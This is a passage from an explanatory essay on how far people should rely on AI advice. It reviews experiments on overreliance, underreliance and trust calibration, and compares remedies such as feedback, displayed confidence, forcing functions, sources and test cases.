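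Under a more plausible outcome-based standard, overreliance depends on how well the machine performs over many similar cases. The person in the example has overrelied by this standard, because they were right 60% of the time and the machine was right only 50% of the time. The main argument for this standard is that harm depends on how good the machine is. A strike on the wrong building kills the same people whether or not the operator's trust was sensible. And if sincerely believing in a machine excused relying on it, a company could eliminate overreliance on a bad product by advertising it well.

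On the belief-based view, the person did nothing wrong. People can act only on the evidence they have, and with the same evidence this person would have been right to follow a machine that really was 80% accurate. They also could not easily have discovered the machine's true accuracy from a dozen rounds without feedback.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where it is expected to outperform them. This definition fits the doctor and the loans, but it doesn't settle the case of the random machine. An experimenter who knows the machine is random expects it to do worse than the participant, while the participant may expect it to do better. Fok and Weld say a key question is what information the expectation is based on. Their candidates include the machine's past performance, the details of the case and the machine's explanation.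 Participants in the drone-strike simulations had no information about the machine's past performance.

It is also debatable whether their belief was reasonable. The experimenters had presented the robot as a helpful partner, but nobody had shown that it was good at the task. On average, online participants rated it as better than themselves. A person who thought the robot was better on every trial should have switched every time it disagreed, yet participants switched only about two-thirds of the time. Judged by their own beliefs, some of them may have relied on the robot too little, even though they relied on it far too much given its actual accuracy. The ratings are too rough to show how many, because someone can think the robot is better in general and still be sure of a particular answer.

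The two answers are compatible if they address different questions. Actual reliability is the better standard for deciding whether a person and a machine work well together, and the usual definition of overreliance uses it. What the person could reasonably believe matters for deciding who or what is at fault. Someone who follows a random machine because of good but misleading evidence needs better information about it, while someone who ignores accurate information has a different problem. Guo's team criticise the usual case-by-case definition partly because it mixes up these two problems.

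### Unearned confidence

A machine can mislead people without changing any of their decisions. When the random robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, though random agreement gave them no reason to be more confident. Many of the answers it agreed with were correct, so counting wrong decisions would not reveal this effect.

RAIR and RSR can't detect this, because they leave out cases where the person and the machine agree. The traditional classification includes those cases, but it counts a right answer that the machine confirms as appropriate reliance, however much confidence the person gains.

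Misplaced confidence can still change what an operator does later, even when the identification stays the same. Suppose a strike is justified only if the operator is at least 80% sure of the target. An operator who knows they are right 72% of the time should hold back. If agreement from a machine that answers at random makes them 88% sure, they will go ahead, and 28% of those strikes will hit the wrong target. An overconfident person may also skip a further check or dismiss a colleague who disagrees.

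In the ChatGPT experiment, by contrast, the published averages imply that people's first answers were right about 70% of the time when the adviser agreed, compared with 63% overall. A rise in confidence of about 8 percentage points would have been justified. Under the belief-based standard, participants who reasonably thought the random robot was good would not count as overreliant, but their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right.

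### Underreliance

Following a machine too little can reduce accuracy as much as following it too much. If a machine is right in 80% of disagreements, a person who always keeps their own answer loses 60 percentage points of accuracy on those cases. Someone who always follows a machine that is right in only 20% of disagreements loses the same amount. The loss was large in the lie-detection experiment, where people who used the better detector were much less accurate than the detector alone.

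The hotel-review experiment shows that underreliance is as hard to establish as overreliance. Participants without explanations rejected about 70% of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, but this doesn't establish underreliance, because the system was right on only half of the reviews they saw, while they were right on 55.5% without help. After the advice, their accuracy was 53.94%, so they would have done slightly better to ignore it. The system had been right 86% of the time before the researchers selected the reviews, and rejecting that much of its correct advice in ordinary use would usually be a serious mistake.

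Measures that reduce either overreliance or underreliance often increase the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI system that recommended an answer with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the system performed well or badly, and the recommender did the reverse. Counting only the mistakes people accepted would have made the devil's advocate look like a success. A third version, which offered analysis without recommending an answer, reduced both errors when the system performed poorly.

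Wrongly switching to the machine's answer and wrongly staying with one's own reduce accuracy equally, but one can do more harm than the other. If wrongly switching does *k* times as much harm as wrongly staying, switching reduces expected harm only when the machine is right in more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of the disagreements. This threshold is 50% when the harms are equal, and 75% when wrongly changing "ally" to "enemy" is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it. In the second case, a person who rejects a machine that is right in 70% of disagreements will make more mistakes than one who follows it, but do less harm overall.

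## Matching trust to a system's actual reliability

A person can rely on a machine too much for one kind of case and too little for another, so simply making people trust machines less won't solve the problem. The usual aim is trust calibration, a match between a person's trust in a system and its actual reliability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes several ways that match can fail.

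### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, and they give examples of the damage each does. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

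Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three systems are right 60%, 75% and 95% of the time, and someone expects 76%, 77% and 78%. The person is almost exactly right on average, but their trust hardly differs between the systems, so it is little help in choosing one.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or occasion. Someone who trusts a system equally with reports and counting, although it is much worse at counting, has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the system's capability changes, whether because a part fails or the situation is different. The Royal Majesty's crew apparently trusted their equipment as much after it failed as before.

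### Routine cases and hard ones

Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, while its user is right on 75% of each. Three quarters of all cases are routine. In the table, deferring means taking the system's answer whenever it differs from the user's.

| Strategy | Right on routine cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
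| Defer half the time on each kind | 85% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Always defer | 95% | 60% | 86.25% |
| Defer only on routine cases | 95% | 75% | 90% |

A user who always defers to the system is overrelying on it in hard cases. But if a warning persuaded them that it was right only 70% of the time in all cases, they would stop deferring and their accuracy would fall by 11.25 percentage points. A milder warning that made them defer half as often in both easy and hard cases would lower their accuracy by more than 5 points. Their accuracy would improve only if they learned which cases are hard.

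They don't have to recognise every hard case, but they do have to be fairly selective. Keeping their own answer gains them 15 points of accuracy on a hard case and costs 20 on a routine one, and routine cases are three times as common. If they keep their own answer on a share *h* of hard cases and a share *f* of routine ones, their overall accuracy in percent is

86.25 + 3.75*h* − 15*f*

Holding out against the system's advice in some cases is better than always deferring only if the share of hard cases where the person holds out (*h*) is more than four times the share of routine ones (*f*). Someone who holds out on 80% of hard cases and 10% of routine ones reaches 87.75% accuracy. If they hold out on 20% of routine cases, the gain disappears. Any measure that makes people reject more advice has to meet a similar condition, but the required ratio depends on the system and the user.

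Telling routine cases from hard ones also makes a user's confidence more accurate when the system agrees. If the user's and the system's errors are independent, agreement should raise this user's confidence from 75% to 98% on a routine case and to 82% on a hard one, under the rule for an ideal reasoner. A user who knows only the system's overall accuracy would be 95% sure in both cases, which is 13 points too high on the hard ones.

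There is also some evidence that people inclined to trust automation are no more likely to over-rely on it. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

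### What the remedies change

Remedies for poor calibration can work in three ways. They can change the user's view of how often the system is right. They can change how much weight the user gives to a particular agreement or disagreement. Or they can make accepting an answer slower or harder, without telling the user anything about the system's reliability.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | What it needs |
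|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Appraisal | Correct answers that arrive soon enough |
| Accuracy stated by kind of case | Appraisal and the weight given to agreement | Test results for each kind of case |
| Displayed confidence | Weight given to each answer | Scores that match the system's success rate |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Friction, though it also keeps agreement informative | A first answer to every case |
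| Other forcing functions | Friction | Users' time and effort |
| Explanations | Appraisal, unless users can check them easily | Reasons that users can test |
| Sources | Appraisal, and a way to check | Accurate sources that users open |
| Uncertainty expressed in words | Weight given to each answer | Hedges that appear where errors are likely |
| Humbler presentation | Appraisal of every answer at once | A change of design or wording |

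### Outcome feedback

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback allowed people to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Feedback also reduced how closely people's own confidence followed the machine's in the study by Li and colleagues.

Six longitudinal studies of corporate credit rating, summarised in the Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, followed people for longer than those short experiments did. Participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI system's estimate and could then adjust their own, over 30 rounds of decisions. They also saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Over three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied on its advice more and they became more accurate.

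Participants still stayed closer to their own first estimates than they should have. Those who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, yet most settled between the two. They did the same with human advisers, but stayed slightly closer to their own estimates. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants. Experience therefore seems to reduce underreliance on a good adviser without removing it.

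The gain in accuracy doesn't show that people learned when to distrust the AI, because relying on it more was better on average in these tasks. Some or all of the gain may also have come from seeing the AI's estimates repeatedly rather than from the feedback.

If users' first estimates move because they have learned to predict what the system will say, its agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. In the worked example, a user who had learned to imitate the system's errors on hard cases would make the same errors, and the system would agree with them.

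In the credit-rating studies, participants who saw the company's rating from the previous year were much more likely to follow the AI if its advice was close to that rating. If the AI based its estimate on the same rating, this agreement adds little evidence that the estimate is correct.

Feedback also works slowly when reliability varies. After 40 cases in the worked example, the user has seen about ten hard ones. The system's success rate on ten cases has a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the gap between the system's 60% and the user's 75%. As with reports and counting, a single running total would hide the gap, so feedback needs to be sorted by kind of case, and someone has to choose the kinds beforehand.

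In the Journal of Management Studies summary, the researchers recommend displays that show an employee's predictions beside the AI's and the actual outcomes, and training that includes both the AI's failures and its successes. These recommendations are consistent with the arithmetic, but the studies did not test them.

### Accuracy stated by kind of case

If the developer has already tested the system on routine and hard cases, users don't have to discover the difference in accuracy for themselves. The interface could show, for example, that the system gets 95 out of 100 routine cases right and 60 out of 100 hard ones.

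The skin-lesion experiment by Cao and colleagues compared different ways of presenting an AI's judgment. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and a second saw its raw confidence as a percentage. A third saw a percentage that the researchers had corrected to match the AI's success rate more closely. A fourth saw the corrected figure as a frequency. For example, they might read that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

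Only participants who saw the AI's confidence as frequencies switched to its answer more often when that confidence was higher. Raw and corrected percentages had no such effect. When a participant and the AI had made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by about 13 points out of 100 if they saw no confidence information and by 10 if they saw the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 if they saw frequencies. When both were right, participants' confidence rose by similar amounts in all four groups.

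A remedy for misplaced confidence should have this effect, but the evidence is limited. Only 50 people took part, and about two thirds of the shared mistakes came from a single image, on which the AI's raw confidence was only 64%. The wording may also have contributed, since a hurried reader could take "51" to mean 51 out of 100, when the stated success rate was 51 out of 72, or 71%.

The frequencies also did not stop people from following wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and participants had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 44% of the time without confidence information and 57% of the time with frequencies. There were only 86 such cases across the four groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants' final answers were right 67% of the time, while the AI alone was right on 80% of the images.

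Telling users how accurate a system is can itself lead them to rely on it too much. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on an AI system more whenever they saw a figure for its accuracy, even when the figure was 50% on a task with two options, which is no better than chance. People may read any statistic as a sign of quality. Showing the user's own success rate next to the system's would probably help, because the decision to defer depends on how the two compare.

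### Displayed confidence

Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. A score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Users can then use the score to separate routine cases from hard ones without having to define either.

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when confidence labels are right or wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system and was labeled high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that exactly half were correct. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone.

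In eight of the puzzles, the confidence labels were well calibrated, meaning that correct suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. In seven, the labels were reversed. In the other five, the suggestions were labelled medium confidence.

| | Well-calibrated labels | Badly calibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Index of following wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
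| Index of rejecting correct advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Each index compares a harmful response with the helpful one, and a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. Badly calibrated labels increased both kinds of error, but most of the harm came from people rejecting correct advice. Even when wrong advice had a high-confidence label, people who had started with the right answer usually kept it. When correct advice had a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it too.

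Every participant saw accurate and inaccurate labels mixed together, so the gap between 20 points and 2 doesn't compare two systems. It mainly shows that people follow labels. Someone who accepted every high-confidence suggestion and ignored every low-confidence one would gain on puzzles with accurate labels and lose on the others, without knowing which labels were accurate. No group received advice without labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much well-calibrated labels would add to plain advice. Everyone also saw the same label with the same puzzle, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the gap.

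People's ratings are a reason to worry about how much confidence developers will choose to display. Participants rated high-confidence suggestions 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence ones 1.87, a difference of 0.61 points. Good calibration raised ratings by only 0.12 points. A company that wanted better ratings would gain more by raising its system's displayed confidence than by making that confidence accurate.

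Fregosi and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which exaggerated confidence made people more accurate, presumably because people respond too weakly to probabilities and the exaggeration compensated. In the worked example, showing 99% confidence on routine cases might persuade a hesitant user to defer when they should. On hard cases, the same exaggeration would encourage them to follow a system that is less accurate than they are. It would also mislead anyone who used the score for another purpose, such as deciding whether a case needs a second check. Well-calibrated scores don't have these problems, but they may need a format that people respond to more strongly, such as frequencies.

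### Deciding first and other kinds of friction

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of a system's answer. Some make people wait for the system's advice, and others make them commit to their own answer before seeing it. These features are meant to make people think about the case for themselves, but they don't show people how reliable the system is.

A 2021 experiment applied forcing functions to AI advice. It asked people to find the main source of carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Forcing functions raised this to 27%, but people without AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with forcing functions (57%) and explanations (56%), and better than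 without AI (42%).

Forcing functions recovered a little under half of what people had lost to wrong advice. They did not reliably change how much people said they trusted the AI, which supports the view that they work by adding friction rather than by changing how people judge the AI. They also reduced overreliance more clearly among people who enjoy demanding mental work, so they may be least effective for the people who most need help.

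Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and people who don't enjoy demanding thought again benefited least. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that forcing functions can even make people more likely to follow a machine. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

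*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested the idea on office work, with data from July and August 2025. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, write a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks and put an error into three of the plans. The 214 participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. Some then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, some did both, and the rest just clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and commented on it.

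None of the prompts reliably reduced overreliance compared with clicking to proceed. The only clear difference was between two of the prompts. People who considered what would happen if a step failed accepted flawed work more often than people who looked for assumptions. The prompts appeared only after people had read the draft and given it a first rating. With 45 to 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

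Having people decide before they see the advice is a stronger form of friction, because the advice can't shape an answer they have already given. In the study of veterinary radiologists, those who answered first agreed less with the AI tool, whether it was right or wrong. In the worked example, if deciding first made the user defer 20% less often in both cases, their accuracy would drop from 86.25% to 84%.

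Asking users to decide before they see the system's answer has two advantages that other forcing functions lack. It keeps the user's answer independent, so the system's agreement is evidence that the answer is right. It also leaves a record of how often the user is right, which is needed to judge whether they should defer to the system. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when combined with feedback, since on its own it mainly makes people less likely to change their answers.

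### Explanations and sources

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether an answer is right. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If checking is just as hard, people can only judge whether the explanation sounds good, which is weak evidence that the answer is right.

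One compromise is to give users only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts, and reports less overreliance with partial explanations. *AI Watchdog* similarly reports that partial solutions worked better than no explanation but not as well as complete solutions. Both tasks have answers that a person can check step by step, so explanations of any kind are more likely to help.

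*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations with sources. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered factual questions with help from an AI system called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

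| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence after a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants didn't give their own answers first, so the figures measure how often they agreed with an answer, not whether it influenced them.

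Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, as a good remedy should. But sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who acts on that confidence. When Theta was wrong and gave only sources, people ended up with the right answer just 31.8% of the time, yet their confidence was half a point higher than when it gave neither sources nor an explanation.

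Most participants (189 of 308) clicked on no sources in the four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. They also took about two minutes when they clicked, instead of one. Because participants chose whether to click, the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Links can still serve as a sign of quality for people who don't click on them, and several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

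The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so people could use them to catch the error. They would have been much less useful if the system had repeated a mistake from the sources.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta said yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. This explanation helped because readers could check it with one simple division. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers found contradictions in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right ones. A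 contradiction was therefore a good sign that an answer was wrong, but a consistent explanation was little reassurance because nine of the wrong answers had one too.

### Hedged answers and humbler machines

A system can also express its uncertainty in words, for example by saying that it may be mistaken. In the experiment by Wu's team, people moved less towards hedged responses than towards neutral ones. Whether this helps depends on which responses the system hedges. Hedging only on hard cases would bring the user in the worked example closer to 90%, while hedging on everything would bring them closer to the 75% they get without the system.

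More detailed warnings might help, since a long answer can contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones, and a single warning doesn't show which claim is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studies how the level of detail affects the way people check a language model's answers. It also cautions that measures to calibrate trust don't always succeed and their effect depends on many factors.

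Humbler presentation means making the system as a whole seem less capable, with a plainer voice, more modest claims or a permanent warning. It is easy to do, but it lowers trust in every case, including those where the system is right. It makes sense where people overrate a system on everything it does, as they did with the robot that gave random advice, where any reduction in its influence would have helped.

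Small changes of this kind may have little effect. In the drone-strike simulations, replacing a talking machine with a text box lowered reversals by only about 4 points. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking a system's reliability and its user's trust during use, reports that a fixed warning had almost no observable effect on its own. A stronger warning might lead people to reject correct advice from the system as a whole, as the low-confidence labels of Fregosi and colleagues did for single answers.

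Modesty about a system is more useful when it is specific. Lee and See say that people base their trust partly on a system's purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. Telling users that a system was built to write reports and hasn't been tested on counting lowers their trust in its counting but not in its reports.

### When the truth comes late or never

Feedback and tested accuracy both depend on knowing the right answers, which may come years later or only for some cases. A bank, for example, learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but never learns whether those it refused would have.

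One way around this is to mix in test cases whose answers are already known. The user handles them like any other case and learns afterwards how well both they and the system did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* planted errors in this way to measure how much people relied on the system, but not to teach them about it. The approach is a reasonable proposal, but it still needs to be tested as a remedy.

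It would take many cases to show that the system is worse than the user on hard ones. For a gap of 15 points to be twice its standard error, the user and the system would both have to answer about 76 hard cases. If one case in every 20 were a test case, with the usual mix of routine and hard cases, this would take about 6,000 cases in all, or about 1,500 if every test case were hard. An organisation with many users could measure the system much sooner by pooling their results, though each user would still need a record of their own accuracy.

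Test cases also have to resemble real ones. If they are easier, they will make the system look better than it is, and if users recognize them as tests, they will take more care than usual. Planted errors may also differ from the errors a system actually makes. A slower but safer method is to draw a random sample of real cases and have experts determine the correct answers without seeing the system's. This costs more, and it doesn't help where experts can't determine the truth either.

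### When the model changes

A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance, so the user's experience may be with the old model. The old impression can persist, as it did in Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment. *CRiDiT* reports a similar pattern during use, with participants leaving their trust unchanged after 16 of 25 drops in the system's performance. The study can't show which interventions would have helped, because the experimenters chose when to intervene instead of randomizing the timing.

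A long record makes the problem worse. Suppose the user in the worked example has seen the system get 95% of 400 routine cases right, and an update then reduces its accuracy on such cases to 70%. After another 100 routine cases, its record over all 500 is still 90%. A user who relies on that record will keep deferring to the system on routine cases and will now be right 71% of the time overall, less than if they ignored the system. The latest 100 cases alone would have shown the drop clearly.

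Updates can also cause underreliance when users keep following a warning they learned from an earlier model. If a new model is right on 85% of hard cases instead of 60%, the user should defer on every case and would then be right 92.5% of the time. A user who keeps the old rule of deferring only on routine cases stays at 90%.

Research on the remedies also becomes outdated. Feedback has fairly recent support from chatbot experiments Jones and colleagues published in 2026. The trials of displayed confidence, stated accuracy, sources and forcing prompts used older or artificial systems. Fregosi and colleagues scripted their AI, Cao's team trained its own image classifier, and the experiments on sources and on office writing both used GPT-4o, which was available by the summer of 2024. These remedies still need trials with models from 2025 and 2026. If newer models make fewer mistakes, and contradict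 themselves less when they do, checking will catch errors less often, and users may be less willing to take the time.

A fixed set of test cases would also help when a system is updated. An organisation could run it on each new version before anyone used it, and tell users which kinds of case had become more or less reliable. With 400 cases of each kind, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points or less, small enough to detect most changes that should affect what people do. Users would then start from these results instead of their records of the old version.
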